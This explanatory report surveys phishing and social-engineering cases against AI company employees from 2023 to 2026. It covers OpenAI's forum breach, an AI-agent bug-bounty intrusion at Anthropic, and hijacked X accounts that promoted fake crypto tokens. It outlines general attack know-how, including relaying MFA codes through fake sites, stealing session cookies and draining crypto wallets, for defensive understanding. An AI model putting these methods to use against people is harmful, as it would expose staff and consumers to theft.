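# Documented phishing and social engineering campaigns against AI company employees

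## What attackers can gain from AI company staff, and how cases become public

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into doing something that helps an attacker. An attacker who uses it against a company does not need to find a flaw in the company's software, because someone with access helps them get in. Since 2023, attackers have tried it on employees of companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), and on staff at those companies' suppliers. They have also posed as AI company employees to deceive outsiders.

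Much social engineering takes the form of phishing, a message meant to make the recipient give up a login or run malicious software. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to a few chosen people. Smishing is phishing by text message, and vishing is phishing by phone. All of these need a pretext, a false story that gives the attacker a reason to make contact, such as being a customer with a broken account or a colleague from the IT department.

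AI companies have begun hiring people to counter the threat. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Their work covers more than phishing. Some of Anthropic's recruits from the US intelligence community monitor the company's own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

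### How a phishing attack runs

Attackers start by choosing targets, using company websites, social media profiles and research papers to learn who works on what and often how to reach them. *Phishing attacks*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to publish no more about staff than website visitors need. This advice probably helps AI companies less than banks, because AI researchers sign papers and speak at conferences.

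*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives several reasons why AI researchers are easy to approach under a pretext. Their profession values openness, so a technical question from a stranger seems normal. AI systems are complicated enough that an attacker can always find a plausible reason to ask. And people who work from home can't ask a colleague at the next desk whether they really sent an email. Employees can guard against this by confirming any important request through a second channel, such as the telephone. They need to call a number they already have, because one given in the request could be the attacker's.

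At delivery, the mail filter can block known malicious attachments and links, and reject mail that falsely carries a trusted organisation's address. It does little against a polite question sent from a newly opened free email account, and nothing against a text message or a call to a personal phone.

If the message arrives, the attack's success depends largely on what the victim does. They may open an attachment that installs a remote access trojan (RAT), malicious software that lets an attacker control a computer from a distance. They may also type a password into a copy of a login page or read out a code over the telephone. The NCSC is sceptical of relying on employees to spot these attacks, because clicking links and answering email is part of their job and no training can teach them to recognise every attempt. Punishing people who click makes matters worse, because they stop reporting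 their mistakes. Device protection can still prevent harm after a click. Up-to-date software fixes the flaws that malware uses, and an employee without administrator rights cannot easily install a program by accident.

An attacker who has only a stolen password cannot log in to an account protected by multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof such as a code or a hardware key. But a fake site can pass both the password and the code to the real site within seconds, then keep the session cookie, the token a browser holds after login. Anyone who steals that cookie can often use the account without logging in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that slightly more advanced social engineering gets past the most common kinds of MFA. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a passkey, prevents this attack because it does not work on a fake site, even if the user is fooled.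 Malware running on the employee's own computer can still steal the cookie.

In the last stage, theft, the attacker uses the victim's permissions to look around, tries to gain more access, and copies anything valuable. Access limits determine how much damage an attacker can do through one deceived employee. Monitoring gives defenders a chance to notice an odd login, a large download or a program contacting an unfamiliar server, and to cut the attacker off before the copying ends.

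The NCSC's guide describes a real attack on a financial company with around 4,000 employees. The company received 1,800 emails that posed as urgent invoices and carried Dridex, a family of malware. Its filter stopped 1,750 of them. Of the 50 that reached an inbox, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. Staff reports were the first sign that anything had got past the filter. In 13 of the 14 cases, the malware failed because the device was up to date. In the other, it infected the machine, but monitoring caught it contacting its operator and the company cleaned the machine within hours.

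These figures are unlikely to hold for an AI company. The filter stopped 97% of the invoices because they were a mass campaign with malware it recognised. A spear-phishing email to eight researchers would be much harder for a filter to detect. The 14 clicks out of 50 are more informative, because the message contained no personal information about anyone. The slides *PHISH FOR THOUGHT* match the NCSC's recommended layers of defence to the stages of an intrusion. Training and reporting disrupt only delivery. Device protection and login security have to deal with what follows a click, and incident response has to deal with an attacker who is already inside.

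All of this also applies to suppliers. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches an organisation through software or services it gets from others. An AI company that gives every employee a hardware key can still lose data if a text message deceives someone at a contractor.

### What staff can reach

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who copies them can run and adapt the model at once, with no research of their own. Weights are also the easiest asset for a company to guard, because they are large files that it can keep on a small number of secured servers. An attacker who deceives an ordinary employee would normally need several more steps to get from that person's laptop to the weights.

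Research methods are much harder to secure. They include ways of designing and training models, preparing data, and making finished models run efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find them in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. A phished email or chat account might therefore be all a thief needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, so a stolen method can save a thief a great deal of hardware. It also stays useful across several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human judgements of its answers. A rival who stole this technique before publication would have gained no working model, but could have improved every model they trained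 afterwards. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use such a method, or a buyer who has them.

Internal discussions include some of these methods, along with business plans and arguments about what to release. Attackers can also learn from them who works with whom and how colleagues write to one another, and use this in their next pretext.

Other staff have access to things that have little to do with research. Support and sales teams, and the outside firms that process data for them, can see customer names, contact details and sometimes more. Engineers who publish apps, or the automated systems they maintain, have access to software-signing keys, the cryptographic secrets a company uses to mark a program as its own. A thief who copied one could make malicious software look like a genuine product. Communications staff and well-known executives control public accounts, where one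 post can reach a very large audience.

The asset targeted gives some indication of who the attacker is. State spies mainly want weights, methods and internal discussions, and their work is most effective if the victim never finds out. Thieves after money prefer data they can sell or use for extortion, such as customer records. Fraudsters who exploit a company's name need only a hijacked account or a convincing imitation of an employee, and the people who lose money are outsiders. These categories overlap, since a criminal can sell a stolen research method to a government and a spy can use a customer list to choose the next target.

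Technique is a poorer guide to who the attacker is, and a successful phishing email is not enough to infer that a foreign intelligence service sent it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes, from roughly one person with some security skill, a few days and up to $1,000, to roughly 1,000 experts with years to spend and up to $1 billion. They asked a panel of about 20 specialists for yes-or-no ratings, and the panel judged social engineering feasible even for the weakest class because it succeeds through human and procedural failures on the defender's side. The ratings are expert judgement and are not based on a count of real attacks.

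### How the public learns of a case

Usually only the targeted company can tell from its logs which accounts an attacker entered and what data they took. The company also chooses the wording of its statement and usually the timing, although disclosure law limits these choices in some cases. In October 2024, OpenAI announced that its existing controls had stopped a phishing attempt by a suspected China-based group (Fortune, 2024), but outsiders could not check the claim about the controls. Filings with financial regulators deserve somewhat more trust because a false one has legal consequences, but they tend to be vague. Constantin quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as reporting that the company had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", but the quoted passage gives no number, date or culprit.

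Security firms collect malicious emails, malware samples and server addresses from many customers, so they can connect an attempt on one organisation with attempts on others. This makes them the usual source of attribution, a judgement of who carried out an attack and how certain that is. The Reuters story *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint attributed one campaign to a Chinese group based on the types of malware, the internet infrastructure, and a choice of targets that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Such evidence is circumstantial, because groups can share or copy tools and more than one government may be interested in the same people, but it is stronger when several kinds of evidence agree.

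A security firm often cannot see whether an attacker got anything once inside. It may also withhold names to protect its sources and customers. In 2024 Proofpoint described emails to fewer than ten people connected with one leading US AI organisation, without naming it, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, so adjectives like "unprecedented" should be treated with care. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the technical details, which competitors can often test.

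Leaks to journalists can reveal what a company would rather keep quiet, but readers cannot question an unnamed insider, who may know only part of the story or have a grievance. Retelling adds more errors. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the reviews placed both companies "at or just below" level three on a five-level scale. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, placed both below level three and identified the scale as RAND's. The difference matters because, on the scale Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), level three defences can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Stopping the routine operations of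 leading state hackers takes level four.

### Six questions and three groups

Since the sources differ so much in what they reveal, cases become comparable only if one puts the same questions to each:

1. Whom did the attackers target?
2. What pretext did they use?
3. Which asset were they after, and did they get it?
4. Which control stopped them, or failed to?
5. Who noticed?
6. When did the public hear of it?

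Companies give their vaguest answers to the fourth question, which the fifth often helps to answer. If an employee reported the message, staff judgement worked. The company's monitoring probably failed if the first warning came from an outside firm or from the attackers' posts on a hijacked account.

This report covers public cases from 2023 to 2026 in which attackers deceived or tried to deceive AI company employees or their suppliers' employees, or posed as AI company staff to deceive outsiders. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a campaign that is included even though it targeted policy researchers and involved an AI company only because the hackers posed as one of its employees.

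These cases, and a few that people often mention alongside them, fall into three groups:

- **Deception established.** The company, a security firm or a target has described the message, call or false identity that the attackers used.
- **Deception suspected.** The outcome is what one would expect from phishing, a hijacked account for example, but nobody has published how the attackers got in.
- **No deception known.** The entry route is unknown or involved no trickery, and the case is useful only for comparison, because it shows what an intruder took or how long a company kept silent.

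Insiders who only misuse access they already have fall outside all three. One example is the alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI in October 2026, which DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) treat as an insider threat in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. Job applicants with false identities are harder to classify. They deceive AI company staff, so Anthropic's warning about them fits the rule, but it describes no individual applicant and leaves nearly all six questions unanswered.

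## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal discussion forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about how the company designed its AI. Nobody has shown that the hacker deceived anyone, but the incident belongs beside the phishing cases because the hacker took employees' conversations about their work.

The breach became public on July 4, 2024, when the New York Times published a story based on two unnamed people who knew about it. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints that story. According to the two people, the hacker took details from an online forum where staff discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its AI.

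Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), another reprint of the Times story. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The two people said this was because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and because the executives did not see the breach as a threat to national security. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

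Some further evidence supports the account from the two anonymous sources, which would be thin on its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had alluded to the breach on a podcast before the story appeared. In the printed reply to the Times about Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute that the breach happened. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. This conflict of interest is a reason to be wary of the story's emphasis, but less of a reason to doubt the basic facts.

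Later articles add almost nothing to the Times account. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) credits the Times and its two sources for the details, and GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* also relies on the Times, so neither is an independent account of the breach.

That account omits the date of the break-in, how long the hacker had access, how many posts the hacker read, and who noticed the breach. It describes access to "internal messaging systems" and theft from a forum, so the hacker may have had access to more than they stole.

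### How the hacker got in

The most important gap is how the attacker got in, which the Times story does not describe and no later account appears to explain. OpenAI's October 2024 announcement about phishing emails does not fill this gap, because it concerned a 2024 attempt that the company said its controls had stopped.

The hacker could have used phishing, for example by getting an employee to type a password into a fake login page or open an attachment that let the hacker copy a session cookie. The hacker could also have used a password leaked from an unrelated website, a flaw in the forum's software, a page accidentally left open to the internet, or a supplier's account. Any of these methods would have let an outsider read the forum, and most of them require no deception.

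For that reason, the breach belongs in the group with no known deception, and even labeling it "suspected" would overstate the evidence. Hijacking a social media account normally requires control of that particular login, and tricking its owner is a common way to get it. The fact that an outsider read a company forum points much less clearly to any one method.

The executives' belief that the hacker was acting alone doesn't show how the hacker got in either. One person could phish an employee, find a software flaw or buy leaked passwords.

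### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The news worried some OpenAI employees more than it seems to have worried the executives. They reasoned that if a private individual could get in, China could too. Aschenbrenner was then a technical program manager working on how to keep future AI from causing serious harm. According to the Times, he sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

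The executives and Aschenbrenner could have agreed about who the hacker was, because they were judging different things. The executives were judging how dangerous this particular theft was, while Aschenbrenner was judging the company's defences. A break-in by an amateur is stronger evidence of weak defences than one by an intelligence service, which would have far more people, money and time. However, the forum's poor defences are little evidence of how well the model weights were protected. The hacker did not reach the weights, and it is unknown whether they tried.

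OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information to outsiders, but that the real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised while working there and that this "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

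OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he raised security concerns but disagree about why the company fired him. Their statements to the Times cannot settle the question. Neither can the gap of up to a year between the memo and his dismissal, which is consistent with either a grievance that built up slowly or an unrelated cause. Neither side's account covers how the hacker got in, so the dispute doesn't affect what is known about the breach.

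OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. By the time the story appeared, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. The Times did not connect the committee to the breach, and any link would be a guess.

### Whether silence was reasonable

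The executives' argument about customers has some merit. People who learn that a thief has their email address can change their passwords and watch for fake messages. OpenAI's customers had lost nothing and could have done nothing with the news. Disclosure laws mostly follow the same logic. Publicity also creates risks for a company in this position, because other hackers learn that the forum is worth attacking and potential buyers learn that somebody has material to sell.

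The stolen information also seemed less dangerous at the time than it might now. Even in June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that its latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. She called the idea that it might later help a bad actor speculative. Meta was giving its own designs away. An executive who held these views in early 2023 could reasonably have seen the breach as a business problem.

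A company can lose valuable information even if a breach affects no customers. A forum where researchers discuss the newest technology is an obvious place to look for research methods. It may also record which experiments failed, and a rival who knows that can avoid the expense of repeating them. Once someone had read this information, OpenAI could not invalidate it as it could a stolen password.

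How serious the loss was depends on which posts the hacker read. "Details about the design" of a technology might mean enough information to reproduce it, or little more than the name of an unreleased project. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, and OpenAI may not know either if its logs from the time were poor.

The executives' strongest argument depends on the hacker having been a private individual, who would lack the hardware and staff to do much with a recipe for training a large model. The Times story doesn't explain why they believed this, though OpenAI may have had good reason. The hacker may have contacted the company, for example, or left a traceable account behind. But "no known ties" to a government means only that the company had not found any, and a private company has limited means of looking. It cannot search intelligence files or compel an internet provider to identify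 a customer. The FBI is much better placed to do both, but OpenAI did not tell it about the breach. Even a hacker acting alone could have sold the material to a government afterwards.

OpenAI's decision not to tell the public is defensible on what is known, but its decision not to tell law enforcement is much harder to defend. A confidential report to the FBI would have avoided most of the harm that publicity might have done to the company, and it would have let investigators check the belief about the hacker's identity. A private warning would also have helped other AI companies, whose researchers were presumably writing similar things in similar places.

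Many people knew about the breach once the executives had told the staff, and fifteen months later two people told a newspaper about it. Two days before the story came out, according to Fortune (2024), an engineer had pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing users' conversations without encryption. That flaw affected customers' chats on their own computers and had no known connection with the forum.

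### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

The Washington Post first reported on October 26, 2026, that outsiders could reach sensitive internal material at a leading AI company without fooling any of its employees. The newspaper had reviewed a draft report by the intruder, Cathedral, a months-old startup that sells AI-based cybersecurity tools to companies and the US government. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws.

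Cathedral used AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents got in by exploiting flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used. This makes the intrusion a supply-chain attack, although a friendly one. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access through third-party tools.

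On nearly everything else the two companies give different pictures. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Ifeng, relay these positions:

| Point at issue | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | The agents found ways in within 12 hours | Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
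| What Cathedral reached | Meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to the absolute minimum | It broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |
| Importance | A wake-up call for every company in America | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

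The two statements about time are compatible. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours cover only the search that succeeded, so the whole effort took days. That is still quick for an attacker who wants trade secrets. The accounts of what Cathedral did in those hours are harder to reconcile. Yildirim writes that the agents found paths to the sensitive information, whereas Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, writes that they accessed it. Someone who has found a path to a set of messages may have read only a few to prove that they could. If Cathedral did hold back, as it says, the amount it read is a poor guide to what a thief would have taken.

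Anthropic said firmly that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. It did not include Slack, the workplace chat service, in that list. In its reported statements, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that Cathedral saw staff messages about advanced models, the claim that most resembles the OpenAI breach. An intruder can read discussions of how a company's code and weights work without reaching the code or weights themselves.

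The salary and job-offer records could also help a spy work out which employees a company values most, and a fake recruiter would be more convincing if they mentioned roughly the right pay.

### Who noticed

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post that its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day. If true, this is a fairly good result. But "some" implies that other activity went unflagged, and the spokesperson did not specify which activity the monitoring caught. It could have been the days of failed attacks on Anthropic's own software, which would be easier for Anthropic to see than a program quietly reading records through a supplier's tool. "The same day" may mean the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If it was the day of the report, the agents would have had access for longer.

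Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral did not disclose everything implies that the company had some record of the intrusion besides Cathedral's report, perhaps its own logs or a supplier's. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws, but how reassuring that is depends on how complete those logs were.

After the intrusion, Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and it told federal officials, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI had told no law enforcement agency about the forum breach in 2023. The public learned of the Anthropic intrusion within weeks of Cathedral notifying the company earlier in October, while news of the forum breach took fifteen months or more to come out. In both cases, the public found out from a newspaper that had obtained information from somebody other than the company.

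### Weighing the two accounts

Cathedral had reasons to make the intrusion sound serious. It sells protection against such attacks, had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and had contracts with at least three federal agencies. Its founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and one of them, Gavin Kliger, later became the Pentagon's chief data officer. Yildirim notes reports that Kliger was involved in the Pentagon's public falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic had the same reasons as any company to describe a breach as limited.

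The most useful opinion therefore comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's request. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought connecting outside applications to company systems creates hard-to-manage risks everywhere, but that Anthropic could have overseen its suppliers better. His opinion supports Cathedral about the flaw itself, but does not settle whether Cathedral followed the bounty programme's rules or how much damage a foreign government could have done by the same route.

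An unnamed Trump administration official was more alarmed, and told the Post that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. OpenAI's employees had made the same argument about their hacker in 2023. The argument is fair as a claim about capability, since a large intelligence service can probably do whatever a small team can, but it is not evidence that China has done it. The official's description also understates the resources of Cathedral, a young company with plenty of money and capable AI agents.

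No published account mentions a deceived employee. Cathedral and Anthropic both attribute the access to third-party software, so this intrusion belongs with the cases where no deception is known, and the evidence for placing it there is stronger than for the forum breach. Some doubt remains because neither company has named the suppliers or described the flaws, and Cathedral's report was still a draft when the Post saw it.

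In a second test a month earlier, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The team said it had reached OpenAI's internal code repository before it reported the vulnerabilities, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Yildirim adds that the flaws exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. If the team's account is right, it got closer to OpenAI's technology than the 2023 hacker did. Both tests make it harder to assume that an intruder who reads staff messages must have phished somebody, though they don't show how the 2023 hacker worked, since nobody in early 2023 had AI agents this capable.

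### Why internal messages are hard to protect

A company cannot restrict access to its chat system as tightly as it can to its model weights, because the system is useful only if most of the staff can read and write in it. Messages accumulate and remain searchable. Companies also connect tools such as calendars and meeting transcribers to their chat, and some of these tools need permission to read messages.

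Defences against phishing therefore cover only part of the problem. A passkey would probably have done little against Cathedral, whose agents got in through flawed software. To guard against that sort of intruder, a company has to limit what each connected tool can read, close the most sensitive discussions to most accounts, and delete messages it no longer needs. These measures also reduce what a phisher can take by deceiving one employee, but they slow down researchers, who work faster when they can search what their colleagues have already tried.

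One Anthropic employee had raised the issue before Cathedral's findings became public. 凤凰网 reports that the employee resigned publicly in September 2026, criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software while handling dangerous technology, and argued on X that such technology should not be launched from a private company's Slack.

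## Hijacked X accounts of OpenAI staff, 2023 to 2024

Between June 2023 and September 2024, attackers took over the X accounts of three OpenAI employees and one company account. They used all four to advertise "$OPENAI", a cryptocurrency token that OpenAI had never issued. Unlike the 2023 forum hacker, who had reason to avoid notice, these attackers could make money only if many people saw their posts. Neither OpenAI nor X appears to have published how the attackers got in, so it is suspected but not established that they deceived the account holders.

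Scammers were promoting the fake token before the hijackings. Tenable's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and GPT-4 Used as Lure in Phishing Email, Twitter Scams* describes how they did so in March 2023, around the release of GPT-4, by email and from Twitter accounts made to look like OpenAI's. The email had the wrong date. The Twitter version was better, and a journalist who received it called it "decent". Anyone could have spotted the fraud by checking the account's handle, but that check doesn't help when the post comes from an executive's real account.

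### The four takeovers

Attackers took over the Twitter account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on June 1, 2023, shortly before Twitter became X in late July. VentureBeat's *OpenAI executive Twitter account hacked to promote cryptocurrency scam* (2023) puts the start at around 6:03 p.m. Pacific time, based on the tweets' timestamps. The tweets offered free tokens "driven by artificial intelligence-based language models". The attackers soon deleted them, then reposted them minutes later with slightly different wording. VentureBeat estimates that the tweets were live for more than 45 minutes but doesn't say how many people saw them.

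A year later, in June 2024, attackers hijacked the account of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Hemant's *OpenAI’s newsroom account on X hacked, promotes fake crypto token*, citing TechCrunch, describes the message from his account as identical to the others. Little else about the hijacking is public.

Hackers took over researcher Jason Wei's account on Sunday, September 22, 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024). Web3 Is Going Just Great's *OpenAI Twitter account once again hacked and used to promote scam token* dates the hijacking to June, along with that of Pachocki's account. Bloomberg's date is more likely to be right, since its reporters were writing the day after the hijacking.

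On Monday, September 23, at about 7 p.m. New York time, the same kind of post appeared on OpenAI Newsroom, an account the company had opened earlier that month for product and policy news. The attackers told all OpenAI users that they could claim some of the token's initial supply, and that holding it would get them into future beta programmes. The promise of beta access gave people with no interest in cryptocurrency a reason to click. Some users could still see the posts about an hour later. OpenAI confirmed the takeover to Bloomberg and said it was looking into it.

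It is unclear whether one group carried out all four takeovers. The token had the same name each time, and Engadget's *OpenAI's X account was hacked to promote a crypto scam* quotes a phrase about language models from the Newsroom scam that had appeared on Murati's account fifteen months earlier. But Murati's tweets were public, so anyone could have copied them.

### How the scam made money

The Newsroom post linked to token-openai.com, a copy of OpenAI's website. When a reporter for The Verge clicked the button to claim the token, the site prompted the reporter to connect a cryptocurrency wallet.

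A wallet is a program that holds the secret keys its owner uses to approve payments. Connecting it to a website normally lets the site see the wallet's address and send it requests, but doesn't move any money. The theft happens later, when the site asks the visitor to approve what looks like a claim for free tokens but actually gives the attacker permission to take what is in the wallet. Cisco Talos' *How do cryptocurrency drainer phishing scams work* describes another version, in which the site tricks people into handing over the keys themselves. Software called a drainer then empties the wallet within moments. Victims have little chance of getting anything back, because there is no bank to reverse the payment.

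The Verge's reporter stopped before connecting a wallet, so the claim that token-openai.com emptied wallets is inferred from how such sites usually work. Engadget says only that it "presumably" did so.

Murati's case is slightly different, because VentureBeat describes tweets that urged followers to send money to an Ethereum address, which requires no drainer. However, *Pink Drainer steals $3M from multiple hack events*, from ScamSniffer, which offers protection against cryptocurrency scams, connects her account to a scam website, chatgpt.build, and to a group it calls Pink Drainer. The tweets may have used both methods, or VentureBeat may have simplified its account. ScamSniffer dates the site to June 2, which is consistent with the timing of the tweets because it was already June 2 in Europe when they began.

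Nobody seems to have published losses for any of the four takeovers. ScamSniffer estimated that Pink Drainer had stolen about $3 million from 1,932 victims, but this covers many hijacked accounts, not just Murati's. One of those victims lost nearly $320,000 worth of digital collectibles. When a single victim can lose that much, an attacker can profit from a post that almost everyone recognises as a scam.

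The fake site was still running after the account had been recovered and the Newsroom post was gone, according to heise online's *Again*, although visitors now saw a phishing warning first. Security researcher Taylor Monahan said in The Block's *String of X hijacks continues as hackers access accounts of Litecoin* (2025) that getting popular wallets to block a malicious address quickly "dramatically reduces the impact" of a takeover.

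### How the attackers may have got in

There are at least five ways to post from somebody else's X account, and each would leave different evidence:

| Route | How it works | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A message posing as X leads the account holder to a fake login page | The message itself, then a login from an unfamiliar device |
| SIM swap | The attacker gets a phone company to move the holder's number to another SIM card, and receives their codes by text | The holder's phone loses service, and the phone company has a record of the transfer |
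| Stolen session | Malware or a malicious browser add-on copies the session cookie | Activity from a new place with no new login, and traces of malware on the holder's device |
| Delegate or connected app | The attacker takes over another account or an app that has permission to post | X's logs show that the post came through the delegate or app |
| Fault at X | The attacker exploits a flaw in X's systems or deceives X's staff | Many unrelated accounts fall at about the same time, with nothing wrong on the holders' side |

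Only some of these involve deceiving someone at OpenAI. In a SIM swap, for example, the person deceived usually works for the phone company.

SC Media's *Nearly $3M in crypto stolen in new Pink Drainer phishing attacks* lists Murati among people whom the group approached while posing as journalists from the cryptocurrency news sites Cointelegraph and Decrypt. ScamSniffer's report, on which the article is based, does not include this claim about her. Its account of the fake interviews comes from victims who ran communities on Discord, a chat service. The "journalists" spent one to three days on the interview, then asked for an identity check, during which the victim added a bookmark containing malicious code to their browser. The code stole the token that kept the victim logged in to Discord, which would not give access to a Twitter account. The link between Murati and the group is the website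 that the attackers advertised from her account, which is evidence of who ran the scam but very little evidence of how they got her login.

VentureBeat also raised the possibility that the hijacking might be linked to Twitter's announcement four months earlier that it would stop offering login codes by text message to anyone without a paid subscription. Security experts had warned that this could make prominent accounts easier to take over. Murati's profile had a subscriber's blue tick, so she could have kept using text codes, but it is unknown whether she did. Text codes would not have protected the account against a SIM swap anyway.

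Phishing is a better-supported guess for the 2024 takeovers. In early 2025 SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, published *X Phishing*, on a campaign against prominent X accounts, including those of large technology organisations. Targets received an email about a new login or a copyright complaint. Some links went through a Google address to get past mail filters and ended at a page that asked for the target's X password. The attackers then locked the owner out and posted cryptocurrency scams. The researchers traced the activity on one server back to mid-2024, about when Pachocki lost his account.

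The timing and type of scam fit, but SentinelLABS does not name OpenAI or its staff among the victims. It also warns that this attacker may not rely only on phishing. Many other criminals were running token scams from stolen X accounts in 2024, so these similarities are weak evidence of a link.

A fault at X is the least likely explanation, though not an absurd one. In 2020 hackers posted a Bitcoin scam from the accounts of Apple, Elon Musk and Joe Biden after deceiving Twitter employees. Williams (2026) reports in *DOJ, X hunt hackers targeting hundreds of thousands of users* that hackers attempted an attack through password recovery. X disrupted it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cyberattack targets hundreds of thousands of X users, DOJ investigates*. But someone with a way into any account on X would probably use it on many famous people at once, before X closed it. The four OpenAI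 accounts were hijacked over fifteen months, which looks more like separate break-ins.

Police can get records from X and phone companies that an account holder cannot. In October 2024, US authorities arrested a 25-year-old Alabama man over the takeover of the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator (McGrath, 2024, *The SEC’s X account got hacked by a 25-year-old*). No similar arrest appears to have followed the OpenAI takeovers.

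### The warning to staff

On Monday morning, before the Newsroom post, a member of OpenAI's security team posted an internal memo warning employees about a recent rise in takeovers of staff accounts and shared a guide to securing their accounts, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

The memo came a day after Wei's account was hijacked and some hours before the Newsroom scam began at 4 p.m. San Francisco time. The attackers may already have had the Newsroom login when the memo went out, and the whole company had only a few hours to change its settings. It's also unclear whether the guide covered company accounts, or whether the people who ran this one had read it, so the timing doesn't prove that staff ignored the warning.

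The only publicly known takeovers of staff accounts in 2024 were Pachocki's, three months earlier, and Wei's. Two cases are hardly a "rise", so the security team may have known of others, perhaps failed attempts or takeovers of accounts with too few followers for outsiders to notice.

### Takeovers at other AI companies

Anthropic lost control of its X account on December 17, 2024. Shahid (2024), in *Anthropic's X Account Hacked As Scammers Promote Fake 'CLAUDE' Token*, reports that the post promoting the token stayed up for about 30 minutes and that the attackers took around $100,000, an estimate from public blockchain records. They reportedly bought 10% of the token's supply and quickly sold it for a profit. This scheme needs no drainer because people buy the token themselves, so a warning about a fake website would not have protected them. One X user mocked the company for having no MFA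 on the account, but there is no sign that this person knew whether it did.

In the same month, attackers hijacked the account of Cursor, an AI coding assistant. ForkLog includes it in a series of takeovers in which attackers sent emails posing as X's support service and urging people to click a link to reset their access. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of phishing in any of these cases, although ForkLog describes the series as a whole, not the email Cursor received.

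A company account can be harder to protect than a personal one. In January 2025, attackers posted from the X account of Litecoin, a cryptocurrency project, and its operators found that the breach came through a delegated account, The Block reports. Delegation lets several people post without sharing a password, which is safer in most ways, but it also gives attackers more people to target. OpenAI Newsroom may well have used delegation too.

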